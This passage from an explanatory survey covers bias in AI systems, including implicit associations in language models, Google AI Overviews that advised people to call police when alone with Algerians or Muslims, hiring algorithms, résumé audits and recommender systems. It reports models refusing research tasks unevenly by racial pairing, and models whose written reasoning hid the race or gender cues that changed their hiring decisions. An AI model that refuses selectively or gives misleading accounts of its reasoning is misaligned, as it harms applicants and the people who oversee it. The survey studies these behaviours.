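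In the second test, models make decisions. In one version, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple called Julia and Ben, then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop, yet the same model overwhelmingly rejects the statement that women are bad at managing people. In decisions about religion, the bias was small and favoured Christians over Muslims and Jews. Decisions about sexual orientation instead favoured gay candidates.

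As with dialect, bias was stronger in comparisons. When Bai and colleagues asked whether one female student should study science, GPT-4 agreed about 91% of the time, against 100% for the humanities. The gap was much larger when GPT-4 compared candidates. The researchers suspect that the ratings used in training contribute to this, because raters compare answers with each other.

Scores on the word test also predicted the decisions. The odds of a stereotyped decision were about 2.7 times as high at a score of 1 as at a score of 0. But to measure this, the researchers gave GPT-4 both tasks in one prompt, with matching content, so the model had just written out its associations when it made the decision. The correlation would probably be weaker if the tasks were separate.

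Both tests are based on the Implicit Association Test for people, but they use only the answers, whereas the original measures how long people take to answer. In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (2025; final version in Nature Machine Intelligence, 2026), Lee and Lai found a closer equivalent in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in those steps. One prompt might tell the model to file men under "career" and women under "family", then ask where "Steve" belongs, and another would reverse the rule. In the paper's example, the model used 64 tokens under the stereotyped rule and 192 under the reversed one.

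Across ten such tests, OpenAI's o3-mini used on average 53% more tokens when the rule went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B showed the same pattern in most tests. For race and gender, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026), a short account for a general audience, says that the models took longer over information that defied stereotypes, "just like humans", a description that omits Claude's results for race and gender.

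### Bias or caution

An August 2026 criticism of the human test raises a problem for this method. Chicago Booth Review's *Are You Biased, or Just Cautious?* reports that Kyle LaFollette and three colleagues reanalysed the response times of more than 115,000 people on 39 topics. They separated how easily people reach an answer from how certain they want to be before pressing a key. Caution was a main factor in the scores. People were especially cautious when the pairings went against the usual association, which made them look more biased than they were. The researchers do not consider the test invalid, but they call for a better one.

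Counting tokens has the same weakness. A reasoning model may write more because an association makes the task harder, or because it checks an instruction that looks like a mistake or a trap. Lee and Lai found some evidence against the second explanation. Whether the task concerned bias came up in 88% of Claude's reasoning but in less than 4% of the reasoning they could read from the other models, so explicit concern about prejudice can't explain those models' extra tokens. But Lee and Lai could not read the reasoning of o3-mini, whose effects were much larger than DeepSeek-R1's. All five models also used more tokens when they had to file flowers under "unpleasant", so part of the effect must come from contradicting associations that are common in the training text, whether or not they are prejudices.

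The criticism does not apply to the tests by Bai and colleagues or to matched guise probing, because neither measures time or effort. Both have other weaknesses, chiefly forced choices and artificial tasks, and Bai and colleagues warn against comparing models' scores directly with people's. Several imperfect methods that mostly agree suggest that safety-trained models have hidden associations. The evidence from decisions is stronger than the evidence from token counts.

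### "I'm alone with an Algerian"

The failures also occur when a query names a group directly. Google puts machine-written answers, called AI Overviews, above its search results. On 20 August 2026, Tangermann and Christian (2026), in *Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, followed up a Reddit user's discovery and searched for "I'm alone with an African". The answer advised them to lock the door, move to a safe place and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe. It added that being alone with someone is a concern only if you feel threatened, then again suggested that they leave the area. They got similar advice about Indians and people from many other countries.

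Other people ran swap tests too. The search researcher Bhaskar Mitra reports in *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query* (2026) that he got a harmful answer for "muslim" but not for "christian" or "hindu". Some users reported harmful answers about other religions too, and Mitra thinks the results varied with place, time and user, and possibly at random. On 23 August a French comedian, Alicia C'est Tout, drew attention to the problem in France. Saliou's *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) describes her searches. When she searched about being alone with an Italian, the answer suggested she enjoy his charm but trust her intuition if she felt unsafe. The answer about an Algerian gave the police's phone number in its second sentence. By 27 August, accusations of racism had spread through the French media, according to Euronews' *Coffee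 for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian* (2026).

Google was not alone. Saliou tried similar prompts on Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude for the French news site Next. All three favoured the Western nationalities she tested over several African ones, to varying degrees, and presented "gitans", a French word for Roma people, as dangerous. Imperatrice (2026) also repeated the experiment with several models and origins in *« Je suis avec un Algérien »*, for the site Numerama. Because these were journalists' tests, not audits with hundreds of repetitions, they show that the answers occurred but not how often.

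Google seems to have responded quickly. Fraga (2026), in *Google corrige busca com IA após respostas associarem muçulmanos e nacionalidades*, reported by 25 August that Google had corrected the answers. A company can correct answers by retraining the model or by blocking a type of query, and someone who repeats the search can't tell which it did. A block would leave the association in the model, where a differently worded query could still bring it out.

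The searches named the group openly, and safety training should work best in such cases. It may have failed here because the answers contain no insult. A rater who saw the answer about an Algerian but not the one about an Italian could take it for sensible safety advice. The stereotype is visible only when the two answers are compared, and raters normally compare two answers to the same prompt, not answers to two prompts that differ by one word. The answers also draw on web pages that the search retrieved, so those pages may have contributed to the stereotype.

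### Remedies and new asymmetries

Counterfactual fine-tuning addresses this gap by training a model on pairs of inputs that differ only in a marker of identity. Kondapally and colleagues tried it on LLaMA-3.1-8B. They trained the model to give the African American English version of each tweet the same rating it had given the Standard American English version, then tested it on pairs left out of the training.

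When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gaps shrank for about half of the 12 traits. Which half is unclear, because the paper lists intelligence and articulation among the improved traits in one place and among the worsened ones in another. When the model rated tweets side by side, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. The method also uses Standard American English as the reference for scoring the other dialect, although the researchers say they do not mean it as a norm. A simple instruction to rate both dialects fairly sometimes worked better than the fine-tuning, but its effect varied a lot with the wording and between runs.

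Another possible remedy is to have a model reason before it answers, but the results conflict. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that this reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, with large differences between models and topics. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found no significant reduction. In their study, stronger associations predicted discriminatory medical decisions.

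Safety training can also make a model treat groups differently in ways it did not before. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but hardly ever when the request was in African American English. In the tests by Lee and Lai, refusals occurred almost only when the rule paired one racial group with pleasant words and the other with unpleasant ones, and the models differed in which pairing they refused more often. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused about 21% of all its tasks, and 84% of its refusals came when the rule followed the stereotype by pairing Black names with unpleasant words. o3-mini refused about 6%, and 85% of its refusals came when the rule paired white names with unpleasant words. The refusals of gpt-oss-20b were split almost evenly between the two pairings.

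Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro described a similar imbalance for gender in *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (2024). They asked GPT models to guess who had written sentences supposedly by schoolchildren. The models attributed stereotypically masculine sentences, such as one about loving football, to girls more often than they attributed feminine ones to boys. In a moral dilemma, GPT-4 rated abusing a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse as more acceptable than abusing a woman. It showed no such difference for torture, which is less central to public debate about violence against women. Fulgu and Capraro suspect that efforts to make the models inclusive caused the imbalance, but they had no version of GPT-4 made without those efforts for comparison. When they asked GPT-4 directly to rank moral violations, the difference between men and women disappeared.

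## Scoring and selecting people

The tests described so far mostly used language models to assess invented people. Hospitals, lenders and employers use software to assess real people. Much of this software generates no text and, like the program at St George's, gives each person a score and applies a threshold. Bias can enter such a system before training, when a developer decides what the score should predict.

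### Choosing what to predict

Employers want to know who would do a job well, but their records rarely measure this directly. Developers therefore train a model to predict a recorded substitute, called the target. If the target is who got hired in the past, the model also learns past recruiters' prejudices.

Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool that discriminated against women, a case that *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) cites as a warning. Reuters reported in 2018 that the tool gave applicants one to five stars and was trained on ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men. It marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Engineers made it ignore those terms but could not rule out that it would find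 other proxies, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so the case shows what such a model can learn but doesn't establish how many women lost a job because of it.

Some health care algorithms have used spending as a measure of illness. Many American hospitals and insurers used a commercial program to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The program ranked patients by the expected cost of their care and did not use race. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one large hospital. Black and white patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the program predicted costs as intended. But the Black patients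 were sicker. At the score where the program enrolled patients automatically, they had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

The gap arose because Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. A program that predicts cost will rate them as healthier than they are. Black patients made up 17.7% of patients above the enrolment threshold, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that the share would have been 46.5% if the program had treated equally sick patients alike.

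The researchers then trained new models on the same records with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores when the target was cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Together with the manufacturer, the researchers also tried a target that combined health and cost. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%, which a more accurate prediction of cost would not have done.

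### The four-fifths rule and 4.2 million applications

Outsiders rarely see how a hiring system treats real applicants. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 short online games, which measured traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model therefore scored applicants from 0 to 1 on how closely they resembled people the employer had already hired, and recommended those who scored above 0.5. Employers probably never looked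 at most of the others, since a position drew 2,404 applications on average.

This system should have been less prone to bias than one that reads résumés. The games contain no names or colleges, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. Researchers the company had paid confirmed that it did so for the seven models they inspected.

American regulators look for bias in selection with the four-fifths rule, which compares each group with the group selected most often:

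impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

A ratio below 0.8 counts as adverse impact if the gap is also too large to be explained by chance. Such a result can prompt an investigation, but it does not by itself make the employer's conduct illegal. Across all positions combined, the pymetrics models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio was 0.90, so the company passed, as its own researchers had reported earlier.

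Bommasani and colleagues argue that this is the wrong calculation, because the rule exists to examine particular jobs at particular employers. Pooling can hide adverse impact, as an invented example with 100 applicants per group and job shows:

| | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 75 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 0.83 |
| Job B | 35 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.58 |
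| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 122 of 200 | 0.90 |

Job B clearly fails, and a gap that large would hardly ever occur by chance. The pooled figure passes because Job A favours Black applicants, but that does not help those who applied for Job B.

When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of positions, which received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. Adverse impact was rare against Hispanic and white applicants (under 1% of positions each) and against women (1.8%). If Black and Asian applicants had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in the positions with adverse impact against them, about 11,500 more applications from Black applicants and 29,300 more from Asian applicants would have gone forward.

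Of the 1,746 positions, 772 had enough Black applicants to test. Of those, 82 (10.6%) failed after a correction for the failures expected by chance in so many tests. Without that correction, the share is 17.6%.

The test's main weakness is that it depends on applicants who stated their race, and about 60% did not. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the problem, because they could not count affected people who left the question blank or positions with fewer than 30 people in a group. The total number of affected applications is probably higher than they reported, but the percentages could be too high or too low, because people who state their race may differ from those who don't.

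The study also has no record of how good the applicants were or whom the employers finally hired. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, says the tools increase racial bias, but the data can't show an increase because there is no comparison with how the same employers would have chosen without them. The data do show that a vendor can remove names, try to debias every model, pass a pooled audit and still disadvantage Black applicants in many jobs. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's official example appears to pool data from different positions and even different employers.

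### Rejection everywhere

When many employers buy from the same vendor, all of them may reject the same applicant. One vendor kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for new applications. In 42 cases, different employers shared a model, so an applicant who applied to both would get the same score each time.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. As a rough guide, if each position had independently rejected applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, about 3% would have been rejected from all four. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's own rejection rate, and still found more repeated rejection than would be expected by chance. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, which is only about 20 people.

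The researchers also had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its models. Even the least successful applicant got 52 recommendations. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulation limited people to positions that similar applicants had tried, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

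Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with a field experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies and found repeated rejection no more common than chance predicts. The contrast is weaker than it looks, because the economists designed their applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and ten separate recruiters may also all reject a weak candidate, so the excess could come partly from real differences between people. This problem doesn't affect the finding about race, because the four-fifths rule compares only selection rates.

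### Why fairness criteria conflict

Even good data on applicants' ability would not settle whether a system is fair, because the usual criteria can contradict each other. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are suited to a job, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A system finds 80% of the suited people in each group, and 80% of the people it selects in each group are suited. It looks equally accurate for both:

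| | Suited and selected | Unsuited but selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 of 50 | 10 of 50 (20%) | 50 |
| Group B | 16 of 20 | 4 of 80 (5%) | 20 |

Yet an unsuited person in group A is four times as likely to be selected as one in group B. The system also fails the four-fifths rule badly, with a ratio of 0.4. The arithmetic forces this result. If *p* is the share of a group that is suited, *r* the share of suited people selected and *v* the share of selected people who are suited, then

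share of unsuited people selected = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × r

If *r* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must also differ, unless the predictions are perfect (*v* = 1) or the system finds nobody suited. Even with perfect predictions, the two groups would be selected at different rates.

Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this formula in 2017, during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that among defendants who were not arrested again, the program had rated 45% of Black and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Its makers replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both statements could be true because the two groups had different rearrest rates. But rearrest is a stand-in for crime and depends on where the police look,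 so the choice of target also affects the *p* in the formula. In the health-care case, equal costs at equal scores looked fair only because the target was cost.

A system can also pass a swap test and still fail every criterion above, because treating identical records the same way does not remove the differences between people's records.

### Résumé tests on language models

Recruitment companies are adding language models that read résumés, and researchers have tested such models the way Bertrand and Mullainathan tested employers, by changing the names on résumés. The results differ even on which groups the models favour.

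Researchers gave the models different tasks. Wilson and Caliskan used three embedding models, which turn a whole document into a vector, and selected the 10% of résumés closest to each job description. An, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100 and assumed a score of 80 would get someone hired. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had newer models decide whom to interview and added details about real companies. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, asked 14 models to say yes or no to giving a candidate a phone interview. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, had five models estimate a salary.

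| Test | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | White names ahead in 85.1% of comparisons, Black names in 8.6% | Male names ahead in 51.9%, female names in 11.1% |
| An and colleagues | Black men 1.4 points less likely to be hired than white men | White women 1.4 and Black women 1.7 points more likely than white men |
| Karvonen and Marks | Black candidates ahead | Women ahead, generally by less |
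| Gao and colleagues | GPT-3.5: white names ahead by 2.1 points. Newer models: no gap, or Black names ahead by up to 3.0 | GPT-3.5: men ahead by 1.9 points. Newer models: no gap, or women ahead by up to 5.8 |
| Keita and colleagues | Less consistent between models | Men's estimates higher by 1.0% to 2.8% |

The age and training of the models explain part of the disagreement. In the test by Gao and colleagues, no model released in 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, found a slight preference for women and for candidates who were not white, and suspect that training meant to correct bias caused it. That would fit the effects of safety training on visible markers of identity, since names are fairly visible. Wilson and Caliskan's models, by contrast, were built from a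 model trained only to predict text, then trained mainly to match and sort documents. Some newer models may no longer overcorrect, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no gap for race or gender. But Gao and colleagues tested only one model from 2023, so their evidence for a change between generations is thin.

Age can't be the whole explanation, because the same model, GPT-3.5, favoured women when it scored résumés for An and colleagues but men when it answered yes or no for Gao and colleagues. It also gave men higher salaries in the test by Keita and colleagues. The researchers may have used different versions of the model, but the tasks differed too. A model might invite more women to interviews and still suggest paying them less, so an audit of either decision alone would be misleading. In VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, An and colleagues report that other leading models also favour women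 and penalise Black men, as GPT-3.5 did in their scoring task.

The results also depended on the choice of names. Wilson and Caliskan first used white names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names, to match the make-up of the US population. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of comparisons and white names in 22.2%. The frequency of the names may therefore have affected the first result. Age may have affected the second, because the white names included Wilbert and Bennie, which may suggest an older man. The percentages count statistically significant results, so they measure how often a group came out ahead but not by how much.

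Small changes to the prompt can create a gap between groups of candidates. Karvonen and Marks told every model not to discriminate, which worked almost perfectly in simple prompts. Adding Meta's location and culture produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in favour of Black candidates in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These gaps vanished when the models reasoned before answering, but returned when the prompt also required candidates to be in the top 10%. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points. Removing Meta's statements about diversity made little difference. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even in the 63 cases where changing the marker of race or gender changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision, so a recruiter reading it would see no sign of bias.

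These prompts were more realistic than most, but they usually lacked a detailed job description. The warnings against discrimination may also have pushed the models towards Black and female candidates. Employers might well include such warnings, so the result still matters, but it may not hold without them.

A résumé's wording can act as a proxy for gender. Keita and colleagues gave women's résumés words such as "empathetic" and men's words such as "decisive", because people often describe candidates this way. In a smaller test that compared men's and women's résumés with the same wording, a male name, title and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of four models playing an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four playing a senior expert. "Male" wording raised the estimate in every case. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third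 and three-fifths of the gap in salary estimates.

Some of the disagreement may be noise or a result of how the tests were designed. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) made 36 comparisons, chosen in advance, across hiring, lending and medical triage. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Switching from rating applicants to ranking them had about as large an effect as changing their names. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents, found that white men's names scored lowest, but calls this the result least likely to replicate. Bias can also vary by field, even in a model that gives consistent results. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly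 in health care.

So language models in general do not favour white men, nor do they now favour everyone else. An employer can learn only how a particular model behaves with the employer's own prompt and jobs. Most of the gaps are a few points or less, but they are not necessarily trivial. In the field experiment with 83,000 applications, applicants with distinctively Black names had a 2.1-point disadvantage, about the same as with GPT-3.5 in the test by Gao and colleagues.

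The tests provide little evidence about religion. Keita and colleagues included Arab applicants, which few others do, but an Arab name does not identify a religion. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026) audited models of the kind used to match people with jobs, but the benchmark had only 79 items on religion, compared with 810 on professions. The tests also examined general models, not the products employers buy. Gao and colleagues report that a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that the software company Workday, which sells such products, must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

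### Removing names or changing the model

Hiding names on résumés leaves many other clues to an applicant's demographic group. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) added cultural markers to anonymised résumés and found that 18 models ranked eight demographic groups in a moderately to strongly consistent order. Karvonen and Marks found that membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college was enough to produce a gap.

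A candidate's name can also influence the résumé summary a recruiter reads. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts stayed largely the same whatever the name, but the praise and criticism varied slightly, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable without consistently favouring one group, so an audit that compares averages could miss the effect.

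Karvonen and Marks instead changed the model's internal vectors while it worked. They found a direction *u* that separates, for example, Black from white candidates, and moved every vector *v* to the midpoint *b* along it:

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Bolukbasi and colleagues repaired word vectors in a similar way, by setting *b* to zero. Gonen and Goldberg had shown that such repairs leave proxies behind, so Karvonen and Marks measured decisions instead of distances between vectors. The gaps fell below 2.5 points, even when the applicant's college was the only clue to race. The models lost between 0.1 and 3.7 points on a test of general knowledge. But the method requires access to a model's internal vectors, which an employer that pays to use a commercial model such as GPT-4o does not have.

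## Recommender systems and unequal visibility

Unlike hiring software, which scores people directly, a recommender scores songs, books, videos or posts. Its choices still affect people, because a musician whose songs are never shown to listeners earns nothing from them. A recommender can be unfair to users, by giving some groups worse or more stereotyped suggestions than others, and to creators, by giving some groups less exposure than others get for comparable work.

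### How a recommender ranks items

Large recommenders usually work in stages. The system first narrows millions of items to a few hundred candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows. It then predicts how likely the user is to click on each candidate, sorts them by this likelihood and shows the top few. Finally, it records what the user does, and the developer retrains the model on these records.

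A classic way to compute the score uses only the choices of similar users:

score(u, i) = Σ_v sim(u, v) × r(v, i)

The sum runs over all other users *v*. The similarity sim(u, v) is high if *u* and *v* have chosen many of the same items, and r(v, i) is 1 if *v* has chosen item *i* and 0 otherwise. If only two people have played a song, and their similarities to the user are 0.8 and 0.5, the song scores 1.3. A song played by ten people with a similarity of just 0.2 scores 2.0 and ranks higher. An item with a small audience has few nonzero terms in its sum, so popular items tend to rank higher even when the user's closest matches prefer something else.

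Another common method, matrix factorisation, learns a vector for each user and each item and multiplies the two, much as word2vec does with words. Developers can also add features of the item, such as its topic or language. None of these methods needs data on anyone's race or gender. But if men and women tend to listen to different music, the listeners most similar to a user will mostly share that user's gender, and past choices become a proxy for gender.

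Exposure is the share of attention that an item or group receives. If *a_k* is the attention that users give to position *k* in a list, then

exposure of a group = (sum of a_k over the group's positions) / (sum of a_k over all positions)

Suppose the four places in a list attract 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users' attention. A group that holds the last two places has half of the places but only 30% of the exposure. Items that never become candidates get no exposure and therefore no clicks, so the records can't show whether users would have liked them, just as St George's could not know how the applicants it rejected would have done.

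### How a small lead grows

Suppose two groups of musicians make equally good songs, but the first starts with 60% of plays and the second with 40%. A recommender gives each group exposure in proportion to its past share raised to the power *a*, and plays follow exposure. The shares therefore follow the same formula as in the example of models trained on generated pictures.

With *a* = 1.5, the second group's share falls from 40% to about 35% after one round, 29% after two and 20% after three. If *a* is 1, the shares stay at 60% and 40% indefinitely, so a recommender that does not widen the gap can still preserve a lead unrelated to quality. Values above 1 are plausible because a slightly higher score can move an item into the few positions that most users look at.

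The example also assumes that people play only what the system shows them. If half of all plays came from people who looked for music themselves and chose both groups equally, the second group would recover to 43% after one round and 45% after two. The loop is therefore stronger when users rely more on recommendations.

In simulations with real listening or rating data, minorities usually fare worse. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) found that recommendations for women, who were the minority in its data, drifted further from their original preferences than men's, whichever algorithm was used. Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024), in *Oh, Behave!*, simulated a feedback loop for music from different countries. Most models reduced the share of local music, and in the long run this affected listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, the most. Such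 results depend on the researchers' assumptions about how users respond.

### Less accurate recommendations for some users

Researchers usually measure how well a recommender serves someone by hiding some of the items the person chose and checking whether the system ranks them highly. Ekstrand and Pera (2017), in *The Demographics of Cool*, found that several algorithms were more accurate for dominant groups. A larger study by Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, also found differences between groups, but these did not always favour the larger group.

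Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson (2021), in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the test with 358,868 users of the music site Last.fm and 6,040 people who had rated films. Recommendations were less accurate for women than for men, though on Last.fm this difference appeared in only one of three measures of accuracy. Accuracy also fell steadily with age. How much a person had used the system predicted accuracy better than age or gender did, and women and older people had used it less.

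That finding doesn't rule out the algorithm as a cause. Anyone who provides less data will get worse predictions, but Neophytou and colleagues point out that people who get poor recommendations may also use the system less, which makes their recommendations worse still. Their data come from a single point in time and can't show whether the low use or the poor recommendations came first.

Women can also get recommendations that fit their taste less well. Lesota, Melchiorre and colleagues (2021) found in *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* that most of the algorithms they tested intensified popularity bias for female listeners.

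### Women authors and musicians

For creators, the best-documented cases concern books and music. Ekstrand and Kluver (2018), in *Exploring Author Gender in Book Rating and Recommendation*, matched books to library records of their authors' gender. Among Library of Congress books whose author's gender was known, women wrote 22.7%. They then sampled 1,000 readers from each of three websites and had four algorithms recommend 50 books to each reader. The table shows the share of books by women, again among books whose author's gender was known.

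| | Amazon | BookCrossing | Goodreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books that anyone had rated or shelved | 30.6% | 40.7% | 37.7% |
| The average reader's books | 39.4% | 41.0% | 44.8% |
| Recommendations, by algorithm | 36.5–40.1% | 39.3–45.4% | 42.2–49.1% |

The recommendations mostly stayed close to readers' habits, and some included more women than the readers' own lists did. When the algorithms used readers' star ratings instead of just which books they had chosen, the results leaned further towards men. On Goodreads, the share of women in one method's recommendations fell to 36.4%, but that version was so inaccurate that a bookseller would be unlikely to use it. The study therefore gives little support to the idea that recommenders inevitably favour men, although it shows that the choice of algorithm affects how many women are recommended.

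In *Break the Loop*, Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021) tested matrix factorisation on data from some 112,000 Last.fm users. Women made up 25.4% of the solo artists it recommended, almost exactly their share of users' past listening. That percentage does not show how far down the list women first appeared. On average, the first woman was at position 6.8 and the first man at 0.6, counting the top place as 0.

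Part of this gap would appear even in a shuffled list, where the first member of a minority usually comes later. When Ferraro and colleagues recommended artists at random, the first woman appeared at an average position of 3.3 and the first man at 0.3. Both came later in the algorithm's lists than in the random ones, which suggests that some listeners got many women and others hardly any. The figure of 6.8 may therefore reflect differences between listeners as well as a lower ranking for women. Recommending by popularity did not always put women lower. A system that recommended the same most popular artists to everyone placed the first woman ahead of the first man, although it predicted listeners' tastes badly.

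### YouTube in Kyrgyzstan

The studies above ran algorithms on public datasets. Companies keep the data and code of their live recommenders private, so outsiders can see what appears on the screen but not which items the system rejected. They usually can't tell at which stage a group lost exposure. Audits of live feeds have concentrated on politics. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) used 120 simulated accounts on X, formerly Twitter, during the 2024 US election and found that right-leaning accounts gained most from recommendations to people who did not follow them.

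An exception is an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, a former Soviet republic where Russian still carries more prestige than Kyrgyz and people stereotype those who speak only Kyrgyz as backward. Parents in the capital, Bishkek, told researchers that YouTube was teaching their children to prefer Russian. Escher, Yrysov and colleagues (2026) tested this claim in *Empire Amplifier*, using simulated users on computers in the country. Students labelled the languages in 10,741 videos by hand.

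New users in Bishkek saw about as many Kyrgyz as Russian videos on the homepage. The balance was similar in Kochkor, a village in a region where almost nobody speaks Russian as a first language. The researchers also searched for topics that interest children or adults, using equal numbers of Russian and Kyrgyz search terms. For children's topics, the odds of a Russian result were 1.5 times as high as for adults' topics, and the odds of a Kyrgyz result were about an eighth as high. Words spelled the same in both languages, such as "TikTok", returned mostly Russian videos.

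In the last experiment, each simulated user watched ten videos and then browsed. Users who had watched Russian videos, or Kyrgyz videos for adults, went on to see mostly videos in the same language. Those who had watched Kyrgyz cartoons did not, and they tended to see even fewer Kyrgyz videos than new users. Simulated children who shared a device with an adult saw proportionally fewer Russian videos. Parents could try this without YouTube's cooperation.

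Escher and colleagues conclude that YouTube amplifies colonial influence. Their audit shows that the platform serves Kyrgyz-speaking children badly, but it can't separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of which videos are available. Kyrgyz cartoons exist, some of them from UNICEF and a state television channel, but there are probably far more Russian ones, with a much larger audience outside Kyrgyzstan. A recommender that scores videos by past viewing would then favour Russian without any rule about language. The pattern also does not hold in every former colony. When the researchers repeated the audit in Algeria, YouTube mostly recommended recitations of the Quran, not videos in French.

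### Language models that choose posts

Some platforms now use language models to rank posts. X announced in October 2025 that its model Grok would take over its entire ranking system, and Bluesky, a smaller social network, has launched a tool that builds feeds with Claude. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them repeatedly choose 10 of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit. The models chose polarising posts disproportionately often under nearly every instruction. The results on gender and minority status were weak, partly because these traits were inferred by other language models from users' profiles and posts, and 48.4% of the pool could not be classified by minority status. Such inferences can also be circular, because the wording that suggests an author's identity may affect which posts a model chooses.

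A follow-up from November, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), avoided this problem. It used 10,000 posts by 1,000 people who had reported their race, gender, age and six other characteristics in a survey. The researchers sorted the posts by date into 100 sets of 100, and had GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash choose ten from each set. The models did this under six instructions, such as choosing the most informative or most popular posts. For each group, the researchers computed

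skew = group's share of chosen posts − group's share of posts shown but not chosen

They also varied the information given to the models to separate three ways inequality could arise. A model might favor topics or styles that some groups use more, rely on likes and follower counts that are already unequal, or respond to an author's stated identity. One version gave the models only the text of each post. Other versions added data about the author's account, the post's likes and reposts, or both, and the last also stated the author's demographic characteristics.

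Working from text alone, all three models under-represented Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points. Only 8.6% of the authors were Black. If they wrote 8.6% of the posts, the average gap of 2.1 points means a post by a Black author had about a 7.8% chance of being chosen, compared with 10.2% for other posts. The ratio of 0.76 would fall below the four-fifths threshold in hiring. The models also over-represented people aged 65 and above by 3.5 points and under-represented political centrists by 4.9. Claude and Gemini favoured men, while GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women.

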